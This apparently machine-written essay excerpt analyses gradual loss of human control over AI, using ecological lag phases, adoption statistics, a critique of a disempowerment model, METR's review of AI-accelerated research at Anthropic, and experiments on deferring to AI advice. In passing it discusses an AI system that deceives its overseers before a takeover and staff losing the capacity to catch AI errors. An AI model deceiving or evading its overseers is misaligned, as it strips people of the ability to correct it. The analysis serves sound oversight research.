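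More searching cannot reveal an invasion if people misidentify the species or the law does not treat it as foreign. Sun, Everts and colleagues (2026), in *Dark invasions as cryptic components of biological invasions*, use the term *dark invasions* for the parts of an invasion that official records miss. They divide the causes into six kinds of uncertainty:

- **Taxonomic:** people mistake the invader for another species. An introduced form of common reed spread through North America unrecognised because native reeds belong to the same named species.
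- **Biogeographic:** nobody knows where the species originally lived. Ships moved many marine species around the world before biologists had mapped their ranges.
- **Detection:** the species is present, but monitoring is too sparse or insensitive to find it.
- **Temporal:** the species has arrived, but its spread or harm comes later, for example after a lag phase.
- **Impact:** the species is already doing harm that people have not measured or have blamed on something else. Only about 10% of non-native species have documented ecological impacts.
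- **Regulatory:** the law does not cover the risk. European Union rules on invasive species exempt rainbow trout, which can displace native fish, because people farm them.

These problems can reinforce one another. If biologists mistake an invader for a native species, regulators have no reason to list it. Monitoring programmes that work from official lists then do not look for it, so nobody collects the evidence needed to list it. Uneven collecting of herbarium specimens can have similar effects.

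Sun and colleagues recommend wider use of environmental DNA, genetic identification, satellite images and reports from the public. They also hope that machine learning will help forecast when a population is about to leave its lag phase. That seems optimistic, since Coutts and colleagues could barely predict simulated lags even with complete data. DNA methods can identify a species only if its sequence is already in a reference database.

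The list of six helps check where a monitoring programme might fail, but it does not measure how large the hidden problem is. Sun and colleagues offer no global estimate and say that no single measure could capture the problem's size. The concept is also so broad that almost any gap in knowledge could count as a dark invasion, and an empty record alone cannot show whether a species is hidden or never arrived.

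Better technology would not close the regulatory gap either. Officials already knew where many American mink were when the European Union added the species to its list of invasive species in 2025, but the EU delayed the restrictions until August 2027 to accommodate fur farming and concerns about management.

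## Whether the causes of lag phases exist in institutions

Ecologists have identified several things that can end a real lag, such as newcomers lifting a population over a threshold. The comparison with AI is useful only if something in institutions works in a similar way. Other researchers have already borrowed from ecology to think about AI. Geist, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *The Ecology of AI Risk*, derived three indicators of risk from ecological models, and Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, describe an Allee effect among AI agents that recruit or launch further agents. But a ministry that buys software is not dealing with a population that spreads by itself, so the comparison needs its own argument. It has four premises:

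- The use of AI, and the loss of control that can follow, feeds its own growth.
- Something holds the process back at first.
- That restraint can give way quickly.
- People find it hard to regain control once they have lost it.

A quiet period followed by acceleration requires self-reinforcing growth and a restraint that initially holds it back. People have time to respond if the restraint gives way slowly, and a late warning does little harm if they can easily regain control.

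### Growth that feeds itself

Kulveit and colleagues give several reasons why AI use might lead to more AI use. Firms that insist on close human oversight may lose business to firms that don't. As more work and conversation passes through AI, staying out becomes harder. They also describe *anticipatory disinvestment*, in which firms and workers stop investing in skills that they expect AI to take over. For example, a law firm that expects AI to review contracts in five years may hire fewer trainees now. It will then have fewer lawyers who can review contracts in five years, even if the AI turns out to be mediocre. An adoption survey would miss this loss because it begins before AI has replaced anyone.

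These arguments from incentives mostly concern how much AI is used. In the planning office described earlier, use was already at 100% while control was intact, so the lag hypothesis needs a loop in which lost control leads to more lost control. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) describes such a loop, adapting Arthur's model of technological lock-in, in which a technology becomes more attractive as more people adopt it. In this version, AI saves people effort, so they delegate more. Results may improve at first, but past a critical level of adoption, errors multiply while people become worse at spotting them. Each person still has a reason to delegate even though the results are getting worse for everyone.

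This loop is plausible, and the models of skill loss by Park and colleagues and by Huang and Vishnoi contain similar loops. But this loop and both models are theoretical, so they are weaker evidence than repeated measurements from a real office would be.

### What holds AI back, and how quickly it can give way

There is better evidence for restraints. One is that AI may make a firm more productive only after the firm has changed much else. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used Census Bureau data on American manufacturers for 2017 and 2021. Firms that deployed industrial AI became less productive at first, but early adopters that survived these losses later grew faster on average. McElheran and colleagues attribute the losses to the cost of adjusting, as the firms had more half-finished goods, bought more robots and shed workers. A manager who sees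 only the early losses might reasonably keep AI to a small pilot for years.

However, the dip is in productivity, not in AI use or human control, and the data predate today's language models. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026), a study of ChatGPT in firms, also stresses complementary capabilities and calls adoption "only the beginning of deployment". The study classified the content of messages but did not measure changes in organisational routines, so it can't show whether deeper use arrives gradually or suddenly.

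Some AI systems are worth their price only if other organisations use them too. Suppose software for planning discharges costs a hospital £30,000 a year and saves it £100,000 a year if every local clinic and pharmacy uses it, with proportionately smaller savings if fewer do. The hospital breaks even when 30% of them use it. Organisations have a reason to leave below that level and to join above it. This is the closest institutional counterpart to a strong Allee effect, and a modest subsidy could push adoption past the threshold.

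But a threshold can also prevent full adoption. *The partial adoption trap* (2026) models AI in health care and finds that poor coordination, lack of trust and established habits can together keep organisations at partial adoption permanently. The problem is worst for systems that would bring the greatest benefit if everyone used them. The model's parameters do not come from data, so it cannot predict how often this happens.

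AI may also spread faster when it reaches a setting that suits it. *Organizational Technology Ladders* (2026) estimates the causal effect of remote work on the adoption of generative AI, partly by tracking which firms hire people with generative AI skills. Firms with more remote work adopted more generative AI. The effect also appeared among jobs within the same firm, so a general enthusiasm for innovation at some firms can't explain it. Like the finding that a weed grows better in wet valleys, this result helps predict where AI will spread but doesn't show that its spread went through a lag phase anywhere.

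A rule change can remove a restraint within a day. For *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, Vincent (2026) interviewed American defence officials about GenAI.mil, the military's AI platform. One said that 20 minutes with a commercial model at home produced as much work as four hours on government systems, where staff could not build agents or connect the AI to their inboxes. One decision could lift those limits, which might greatly increase the AI's use. Another official had already told staff not to bring in any work they hadn't run through AI at least once. Both accounts are anecdotes from anonymous officials.

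Price could work the same way. If AI processes a case for £3 and a clerk does it for £2, an office has no financial reason to switch. If the price of AI falls to £1.50, that office has a reason to switch, and so does every office with similar costs. More capable AI could have a similar effect, as in Park and colleagues' model, where skill drops sharply once AI is good enough. Both mechanisms seem likely, but an example of either one ending a long quiet period in an institution would be more persuasive.

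Repeated offers from vendors resemble propagule pressure. If a manager has a 10% chance of accepting each sales pitch and hears one every quarter, the chance of refusing them all for five years is about 12%. Buyers can also seek out offers. After the Pentagon broke with one AI supplier, generals and commanders began calling small AI companies, as Stone reported in *Pentagon's ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals* (2026). Refusing one product may therefore bring in several others.

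Two causes of biological lags have no good counterpart in institutions. One is the wait for seeds to reach better habitat by chance, since people mostly decide where to install software. The other is natural selection, which can adapt a species to a new habitat over many generations but doesn't adapt an AI system to a particular office. Staff may learn to use the system better, but they can do that in months and can copy what works elsewhere.

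### Regaining control

The Pentagon's break with its supplier Anthropic is also a useful test of whether lost control is hard to regain. The military used Anthropic's Claude models for research and intelligence analysis, but the company refused to drop limits on using them for mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, as O'Brien and Toropin reported in *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic technology* (2026).

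The models were hard to remove. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, told Vincent and other reporters that relying solely on one model had been a mistake. By September the military had moved about 90% of its classified work to other companies' models. It stopped using Claude by early October, according to *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), a Korean report that cites the BBC. That was about eight months after the break. The original target was the end of August, but the military missed it because Claude was part of several systems. Palantir runs one of those systems, and its technology chief said the change had no operational impact (Stan, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*, 2026), though Palantir has an obvious interest in saying so.

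Even a military that depended heavily on one model could replace it within a year, which is good evidence that deep integration doesn't always entrench a model. But the Pentagon replaced Claude with models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, so the episode shows that it could switch suppliers, but not that it could do the work without AI. A small hospital would also have less money and fewer engineers to make such a switch.

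Replacing human skill may take much longer. In Park and colleagues' model, a society that delegates a skill for a decade would need centuries of practice without AI to recover it. To prevent the loss, they recommend "fire drills" in which people work without AI. Doing 20% of tasks this way would preserve 92% more skill than otherwise when AI's capability is 90% of expert level. If that increase is relative to the model's average skill of 0.16 at that level, skill would rise only to about 0.31.

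The estimate of centuries depends on the model's assumptions about how people relearn, which still need testing. Unlike a whole society, an institution can also hire people who learned the skill elsewhere. Control is therefore hardest to regain when every institution in a field has stopped training people.

### Sahoo's estimate of when recovery becomes impossible

Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, argues that advanced AI systems draw officials' attention to dramatic, immediate problems. In this account, officials move money and experts from prevention to crisis response, lose the capacity to make long-term decisions, and delegate more of them to AI. The values built into the AI then stay fixed because few people can still challenge them. Sahoo estimates that human capacity would pass an irreversible threshold after 15 to 20 years.

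The model has two main equations:

C(t+1) = C(t) × (1 − δD(t) − αu(t))

D(t) = f(S(t), 1/C(t))

- **C** is people's capacity to contest and change the AI's recommendations.
- **D** is the share of decisions about resources that institutions make without human deliberation.
- **S** is how strongly AI amplifies attention-grabbing issues.
- **u** is 1 in a year when people's capacity goes unused, and 0 otherwise.
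- **δ** and **α** are the yearly losses from delegation and disuse, which Sahoo sets at 8% and 9%.
- **f** is a function that rises as S rises or as C falls.

If AI makes half the decisions and people still use their capacity, they lose 4% of it that year. If AI makes all the decisions and the capacity goes unused, they lose 17%.

The first equation has no term that can raise capacity, such as one for hiring or training people, so irreversibility is built into the equation rather than derived from it. Sahoo presents the threshold as robust because it appears under slow, medium and fast losses, but any continuing loss would eventually take capacity below any threshold. Sahoo also reports that a full set of reforms leads to recovery, which the equation as written cannot produce.

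The date depends on the assumed losses and on the threshold, but Sahoo gives no number for the threshold and no formula for f. The threshold's effect is easiest to see in the simplest case, where AI makes every decision from the start and human capacity goes unused. The time for capacity to fall to a fraction θ of its starting level is then ln θ / ln(1 − δ − α).

| Point of no return, as a share of starting capacity | 5% yearly loss | 17% yearly loss | 30% yearly loss |
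|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 14 years | 4 years | 2 years |
| 25% | 27 years | 7 years | 4 years |
| 10% | 45 years | 12 years | 6 years |
| 5% | 58 years | 16 years | 8 years |
| Sahoo's reported time | 40–50 years | 15–20 years | 8–12 years |

An institution that loses 17% of its capacity each year would have about 3.5% of its starting capacity left after 18 years. At half that rate of loss, it would still have about 20%. The same date could therefore correspond to very different levels of remaining capacity.

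The evidence for the 8% and 9% is poor. Sahoo draws on research about outsourcing, privatisation and the loss of skills, but some of the cited figures are losses per month or per task. For example, Sahoo cites a monthly fall of 10–15% in people's ability to correct AI and then treats it as a yearly rate, although a loss of 10% a month compounds to about 72% a year.

Some of the sources also seem unable to support the figures. Sahoo cites a paper whose title begins "No temporal decay" as the source for a 10–20% monthly loss in cognitive skill. The only figure that matches 8% exactly is about the privatisation of British prisons and comes from a 1989 book, but Britain's first privately run prison opened in 1992. Adding 8% and 9% could also count the same loss twice, because people who hand over a task usually stop practising it.

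Sahoo tests part of the account against the American federal budget. Spending on prevention fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024. Sahoo describes this as a fall from 86% to 52% of all federal spending, but the government spent about $2.7 trillion in 2007, so $150 billion was closer to 5%. Even with correct percentages, a fall in spending would not show that officials had lost the ability to overrule AI.

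Sahoo acknowledges that the parameters are very uncertain and calls for more than 30 years of data from several institutions. The idea that overworked institutions stop maintaining the expertise they need for oversight is still worth testing, but the figure of 15 to 20 years should have almost no influence on planning. It is also unclear whether the model contains a real lag. Sahoo describes capacity as declining exponentially, which means at a constant rate. The yearly loss could rise from under 1% to 17% as delegation grows, but whether it would rise gradually or suddenly depends on the missing formula for f.

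### How AI differs from an invader

Weeds spread without anyone's approval, but institutions can refuse AI, and extending it to a new department usually requires a budget or a manager's consent. An unnoticed or unauthorised surge is therefore less likely than in an invasion. However, competitive pressure can make AI hard to refuse, and a manager can hand over a whole department's work at once, so sudden changes that someone has authorised are more likely.

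A single model update can reach thousands of offices overnight, which makes sudden change more likely. Weeds usually spread from place to place, so people in one region can learn from an invasion in another, as California's officials learned from the spread of seaweed in the Mediterranean. If every office receives the same update at once, none can serve as a warning to the rest. But a supplier can also withdraw a faulty update everywhere at once.

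Developers improve AI deliberately, which also makes sudden change more likely. A useful mutation may take decades to appear in a small population of plants, but an office with three AI users can receive the same improved model as one with three thousand. Limited use today is therefore weak evidence that a system will remain unsuitable for more important work. The ecologists at Lake Mendota had no warning of the cold summer, but developers usually announce new models, so an office at least knows when to test its staff's control again.

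Finally, the people whom AI displaces are often the ones who monitor it. Suppose an AI system makes 100 serious errors in a year and staff catch 90. A few years later it handles more work and makes 200, but the remaining staff catch only 45% of them. Staff still log 90 errors a year, while uncaught errors have risen from 10 to 110. Recording effort falls as the problem grows, which makes an apparent lag more likely. This could also contribute to a real lag if managers trust the system more because errors go uncaught, and then cut staff further.

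### Whether people would resist

Jedlička objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment leave out the feedback that would slow it. Resistance can provide that feedback, because more people have a reason to organise against AI as it displaces more workers. AI's spread could then stall at a moderate level, and a long quiet period might mean that opposition is working rather than that a surge is coming.

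History gives this some support. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers did the same in the 1830s. In 2023, American screenwriters demanded rules to protect them from AI. Jedlička notes that many of the workers now at risk are highly skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise than earlier workers. Countries also differ in their labour protections and how tightly they control AI, which makes a uniform worldwide slide less likely.

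Unlike plants and water fleas, people can also act on a forecast before it comes true. Jedlička uses the term *social singularity* for the point when reactions to the expected arrival of very advanced AI become strong enough to redirect its development. If enough people believed a warning of disempowerment, their reactions could therefore prevent the disempowerment.

The best reply is that resistance works only while institutions need people, and AI may reduce that need. For example, soldiers can refuse to suppress a revolt, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that automated security forces could remove that check and might predict and stop unrest before it grew. Remedies could also create new dependence. If a government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, people would regain some spending power but rely on a state that no longer needed their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues compare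 this to countries that live on oil revenue, whose governments can be less responsive to citizens.

This reply is much stronger for a distant future than for today. The screenwriters could bargain because studios still needed them. But resistance has to come while people are still needed, and rising incomes could delay it. Jedlička also accepts that events could follow the gradual account for a long time before unrest broke out, seemingly without warning.

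### Two rival accounts

Human control might instead decline steadily, at a constant rate. Or it could disappear suddenly without a quiet period, for example when a ministry replaces a whole department with AI in its first month of using it. The accounts make different predictions about repeated tests of control:

| | Lag | Steady decline | Sudden loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Early tests** | Little decline, then a much faster one | The same rate of decline throughout | No decline before the loss |
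| **Forecasts from early tests** | Miss the date of the change | Predict later losses fairly well | Give no warning |
| **Offices that adopted AI at different times** | Many speed up only after a delay | Those that have used AI longest have lost the most | Losses follow particular decisions or updates, even in new users |
| **Evidence against it** | The rate never rises | The rate rises sharply and stays high | Control was already falling well before the event |

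An update could also end a lag in many offices on the same day, which would look like a sudden loss to anyone without earlier tests. A takeover by an AI system that had been deceiving people would be even harder to classify, because its earlier good behaviour would look like a lag from outside even if the staff's skills had not declined.

Steady decline is the simplest of these accounts and a sensible assumption until repeated tests show that the rate has changed. But sudden loss deserves as much attention as a lag, because many of the restraints on AI are rules, budgets and contracts, which a manager can remove however long the office has used AI.

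## Adoption statistics and the timing of AI's spread

Hardly anyone has repeatedly tested human control over AI, but statistical agencies have tracked the use of AI for years. If AI enters institutions after a lag, its use should stay low for a while and then grow faster. The statistics show one clear change of this kind, around the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, and fairly steady growth since. The biggest jump in American figures since then came from a new survey question.

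### Three versions of one question

The US Census Bureau asks firms about AI every two weeks in its Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which represents all American businesses with employees except farms. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, explains that each round goes to about 200,000 businesses from a sample of 1.2 million, so each business answers every twelve weeks. The Bureau has used three versions of its main question:

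- **September 2023 to November 2025:** did the business use AI in "producing goods or services" in the last two weeks? The share answering yes rose from 3.7% to about 10%, according to Tabarrok (2026), in *AI and Employment*.
- **From 17 November 2025:** did it use AI in "any of its business functions"? Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* gives 17.3% for the first survey with this wording and 24.6% for the one covering late September and early October 2026.
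- **From 19 October 2026:** did it use "Super Intelligence or SI", formerly called AI, in any of its business functions? An executive order had changed the government's name for AI.

The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* treats the first rewording of the question as a natural experiment, because measured use rose from 10% to 17% as soon as the question changed. Firms had started to report AI in marketing, administration and finance, which the old question left out. At the earlier rate of growth, that rise would have taken about fifteen months.

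Some people at the Bureau opposed the change. In Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption*, an economist who works on the survey objects that the change meant starting again and losing the ability to track the growth in adoption from 2023 to 2025. Ramp, a business payments company, defends the new question because much useful work happens in the back office. The new question probably does measure AI use better. But for detecting a change in the rate of growth, a narrow question kept unchanged is more useful than a broad new one. The Bureau could have had both benefits by asking half the firms the old question for a few months.

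The second rewording may cause similar trouble. IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (2026) reports that more firms answered "do not know" once the survey asked about Super Intelligence. The Bureau also changed the examples in the question, which now include generative tools for marketing and coding. Any change this winter in the share of firms answering yes could be due to the new name, the new examples, real changes in use, or a combination of these.

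### Testing for a change of rate

The two longer stretches of the Census series can still be compared if growth is calculated separately within each. Adoption usually follows an S-shaped curve, because growth slows when few firms are left to adopt. On the simplest such curve, the *odds* of use (the share of firms that use AI divided by the share that don't) grow by the same percentage every year. If a lag had ended, the odds would start to grow faster.

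| Measure of growth | Old question, 2023–2025 | Broader question, 2025–2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage points a year | About 3 | About 8 |
| Growth in the share of firms, per year | About 60% | About 50% |
| Growth in the odds, per year | 60–70% | About 65% |

The odds of adoption grew at about the same rate in both periods, so this test gives no sign that a lag ended between 2023 and 2026. Measured in percentage points, adoption was almost three times as fast in the later period. But the broader question started from a higher level, and an S-curve is steeper in the middle than at the beginning even when the odds grow at a constant rate.

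Slight evidence suggests that AI adoption accelerated within 2026. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that use ranged between 17% and 20% from December to May. If it was 20% by early May, the odds of use grew at about 50% a year before then and nearly 80% a year afterwards. This is less than the doubling suggested earlier as a test of the lag hypothesis, and it depends heavily on the May figure, since the two rates would be about equal if the true share that month was half a point higher.

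People have misread short stretches of data before. Willison recalls a September 2025 chart showing AI use at firms with at least 250 employees falling from about 14% to 12% over the summer, which looked like the start of a decline. Use at these firms, as measured by the broader question, then rose from about 30% in February 2026 to 41% in October.

The lag hypothesis also predicts that forecasts will miss the change, but firms' own forecasts have been fairly accurate. The Federal Reserve (2026) notes that about 9% of firms at the start of 2025 planned to be using AI within six months, and that actual use in June was in line with this. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) reports that firms' answers the following winter implied that use would reach 22% within six months. Later surveys suggest that it reached about that level in the summer. Firms' earlier forecasts were less accurate.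 The trade publication TechInformed describes a study in which adoption first fell short of firms' expectations, then exceeded them, and converged with them in late 2025.

However, the Census series began ten months after the release of ChatGPT, so it could have missed an earlier lag. Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, asks firms with at least ten employees whether they use any of a list of AI technologies, such as speech recognition or machine learning. About 8% did in both 2021 and 2023, rising to 13.5% in 2024 and 20% in 2025. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), which uses records of payments by American firms, also describes a jump after ChatGPT's launch and a steady rise since.

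This looks like a quiet period followed by faster growth, but the most likely cause was a much better and cheaper product that reached everyone at about the same time. That is more like the arrival of the fig trees' missing wasps than a population slowly growing past a threshold. A statistician could hardly have predicted the faster growth from the European figures for 2021, though someone following the development of language models might have had some warning.

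### Counts and denominators

Surveys of AI use give very different results for the same period. *Every AI Adoption Number Is True* (Brown, 2026) discusses American figures of 18%, 41% and 78% from late 2025. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) adds one estimate based on payments and another from a survey of respondents in 97 countries. Much of the disagreement arises because the surveys count different things.

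| Survey or index | Who is counted | What counts as use | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Census Bureau | US employer businesses except farms, each counted once | AI in any business function in the last two weeks | 24.6%, autumn 2026 |
| Real-Time Population Survey | US workers | Generative AI for their job | About 41%, late 2025 |
| Atlanta Fed | US businesses, weighted by number of employees | An executive says that the firm uses AI | About 78%, late 2025 |
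| Ramp AI Index | US businesses in Ramp's payment records | A payment for AI during the month | 55.9%, September 2026 |
| McKinsey | 1,719 respondents in 97 countries | Regular AI use in at least one business function | Nearly 90%, May–June 2026 |
| Eurostat | EU firms with at least ten employees | At least one AI technology from a list | 20%, 2025 |

Weighting firms by employment can change the adoption rate a lot. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, 18% of firms used AI, but those firms employed 32% of workers. This doesn't mean that 32% of workers used AI, because all the staff of a 40,000-person bank would count towards that figure even if only one department used it. The choice of sample also affects the result. More than a third of McKinsey's respondents worked for organisations with revenue above a billion dollars, and Ramp's records cover only its own customers.

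Denominators matter even more for reports of harm. Suppose an agency records 20 incidents among 1,000 AI-assisted decisions one year and 80 among 4,000 the next. The number of incidents has quadrupled, but the rate is 2% in both years. A newspaper that printed only the counts would suggest the system was getting worse, when staff were just using it four times as often. Still, four times as many people have been harmed, so the agency needs the count to plan compensation and the rate to judge whether decisions have become riskier.

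A steady rate can also hide a growing problem if staff check a smaller share of decisions than before. The agency therefore needs to record how many decisions they check, much as the corrected model for plant specimens uses the total number collected.

Government inventories of AI uses have no such denominator. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, compared the inventories of eleven agencies and found that reported uses rose from 571 in 2023 to 1,110 in 2024, and uses of generative AI from 32 to 282. But an entry may be anything from a transcription tool for ten people to a system that helps process thousands of benefit claims. Part of the increase may also come from better reporting, because the White House budget office issued new reporting instructions between the two inventories. The inventories leave out the Defense Department, whose dependence on a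 single AI supplier became obvious only when it had to replace the supplier's models.

A more useful inventory would give the number of decisions each system affects, the total number of decisions of that kind, and the share that staff make without the system. Two years of those figures would show whether AI was taking over more of an agency's work or the agency had just listed more of its software.

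### Speed at an AI laboratory

The laboratories that build AI have probably adopted it most extensively. If other institutions follow them, they might give an early view of what happens when AI does a large part of skilled work. The most detailed outside study is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models. According to Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), METR examined whether the growth of Anthropic's capabilities had sped up and how much of any acceleration was due to AI.

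METR spent eleven weeks, from August to October 2026, reviewing Anthropic's internal data and held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic staff. The data included training compute, staff numbers and benchmark scores for unreleased models. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that METR did not ask to try those models itself.

The main measurement was a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast the score rose before and after October 2025:

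- In the main analysis, it rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score.
- Other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9 times.
- Including models from all developers reduced the estimate to 1.4 times.

Most of METR's team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though a speedup of around 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration and that other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next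 year.

Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, arguing that it could help other developers go faster. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the redacted material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR could say where it relied on this evidence but not what it was, so the public estimate of 1.9 is only part of the case for "about twice".

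Even so, this is better evidence of a real change in rate than any adoption survey provides. It also shows how incomplete records can hide such a change. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who saw only released models could explain the data as a single step up followed by progress at the old pace. The unreleased models make a lasting acceleration more plausible, though a slow stretch at Anthropic before October 2025 could still have exaggerated the contrast.

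Anthropic's own warning may have come late. In the public version of its August Risk Report, Anthropic wrote that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR had a private version of the report and calculated a factor of 1.97 from one leading indicator. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Anthropic announced on 10 November that it had met the threshold, citing what it expected from future models. If the mid-July models had already crossed it, the announcement came almost four months late.

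Doubling the rate of AI progress could require a much larger speed-up in researchers' labour, according to Cotra (2026), *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Progress comes from both training compute and better algorithms. If each had contributed half of the earlier growth and compute kept growing at the same pace, algorithmic progress would have to triple for the total to double. Cotra puts the necessary increase at two to three times. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, so their labour would have to speed up by roughly the square of that, or four to nine times. The square depends on a very simple model in which labour and experiments matter equally. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study or see the redacted evidence. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said that AI made them about twelve times faster at their own work, which METR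 treated as very loose evidence.

None of these figures measures loss of control. METR measured how fast the models were improving, and a laboratory could double that rate with very different amounts of human control. Its researchers might choose every experiment, understand the results and reject many of the AI's suggestions, while AI does the coding ten times faster than they could. Or they might approve whatever the AI proposes. METR also reports that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training, which suggests that people still had a large role in October.

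However, speed could eventually weaken control. One researcher told METR that staff used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and now try far more ideas. A researcher who once checked five experiments a week and now has twenty must spend a quarter as long on each, or let AI do some of the checking. METR's study was not designed to find out which is happening. To do that, an evaluator would need to record how long staff spend on reviews, how many planted errors they catch, and how often they overrule the AI.

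### Factory electrification

AI can spread quickly in a favourable setting, as it has in laboratories. Older technologies can help explain why its main effects may still come long after it is widely used. The best-known example is the electrification of American factories, which the economic historian Paul David compared with computers in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990).

Public power stations opened in London and New York in 1882. In 1899, electric motors supplied only about 5% of the power that drove machinery in American factories. They supplied roughly half by 1919 and more than three quarters by 1929. In the 1920s, about forty years after the stations opened, manufacturing productivity grew much faster than it had in the previous decade.

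The delay had a lot to do with factory layout. A steam engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried the power down to each machine. Many owners first replaced the engine with one large motor and kept the shafts, so little else changed. The larger gains came when they gave each machine its own motor. They could then arrange machines in the order of the work, put up lighter single-storey buildings, and stop one machine without stopping the rest. These changes often meant building a new factory, so an owner whose steam plant still worked had good reason to wait.

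The wait ended because power companies made electricity cheaper, engineers and managers learned how to design the new layouts, and firms built many new plants in the 1920s. David calculated that the growth in electric motors could account statistically for about half of that decade's acceleration in manufacturing productivity.

Historians disagree about how much of the American surge in productivity electricity explains. David and Gavin Wright later gave more weight to the labour market, because immigration fell after the First World War, wages rose, and factory owners had a stronger reason to reorganise. Cristiano Ristuccia and Solomos Solomou compared manufacturing in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Japan, and found no general boost to productivity from electrification. If electricity alone had caused the American surge, a similar one should have appeared more widely. The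 American delay is well documented, but its length may be due as much to wages and investment as to the time people need to learn a technology.

The spread of electric motors doesn't look like a lag phase. On the rounded figures above, the odds that a unit of factory power was electric grew by about 16% a year from 1899 to 1919 and by about 12% a year in the 1920s. Productivity took off while adoption was, if anything, slowing down, so an observer could not have foreseen the takeoff even from perfect adoption statistics.

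The statistics would also not have shown which factories could return to steam. A factory that had replaced its steam engine with a motor but kept the shafts could have reinstalled an engine, while a single-storey plant built around hundreds of small motors would have had to be rebuilt, yet both counted as electrified. With AI, the equivalent change comes when an office removes the staff, records and procedures it would need to work without AI, which may happen long after every employee has started using it. Electricity never made decisions for people, though, so the comparison applies to how hard it is to go back, not to how well people can judge a machine's recommendations.

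### Work handed over whole

Some newer statistics come closer to measuring delegation. The Anthropic Economic Index classifies samples of conversations with the company's Claude models. A conversation counts as *directive* when the user hands over a complete task with very little back-and-forth. On Claude's consumer app, the directive share rose from 27% in late 2024 to 39% in August 2025.

The apparent shift toward a large handover did not simply continue. A broader category, *automation*, also includes conversations in which the user mostly passes errors back to Claude until the task is done. It fell from 49% of conversations in August 2025 to 45% in November. The mix of users, their tasks and the model all changed between those months, and any of these changes could have affected the figure. The consumer sample also leaves out businesses that build Claude into their own software. In a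 separate sample of that traffic from August 2025, 77% was automation.

Even a reliable measure of the directive share would not show how much control users keep over decisions. One lawyer might have the model write the first draft of a contract and then spend an hour correcting it, while another might discuss every clause with the model and accept all its advice. The index would class the first conversation as automation and the second as collaboration, although the first lawyer kept more control.

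Other common measures of AI's effects are no better suited to the purpose. In the Census survey of November 2025 to February 2026, 95.7% of firms said that AI had not changed their total employment over the previous six months, almost the same share as two years earlier. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. While 69% of firms used AI, nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity over three years, and executives used AI for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. These results are good evidence that AI has not replaced workers on a large scale so far, but a firm's employment could stay the same even if its staff stopped checking what the AI recommends.

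Adoption data measure how many institutions and decisions AI could affect, and how fast that number is growing. Investigators can use the data to choose where to test human control first, such as at large firms, AI laboratories and agencies that have just extended an AI system to thousands of new cases. They have to test directly whether the people there can still refuse a system's recommendation.

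## Experiments and case reports on human control over AI-assisted decisions

In experiments, most people who ask an AI system for help accept its answer even when it is wrong. It is less clear whether people also lose the ability to work without AI, because studies of doctors in Poland and Norway had different results. Nearly all of this evidence comes from observing individuals for a few hours or months. The best-documented cases of institutions that refused for years to overrule an automated system involve older and much simpler software.

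### Accepting wrong advice

Shaw and Nave gave 359 people in a university laboratory seven puzzles, each with an obvious but wrong answer. In a classic puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball together cost $1.10, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. A third of the participants worked alone, and the rest could consult ChatGPT. Hidden instructions made ChatGPT give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, each with a short explanation.

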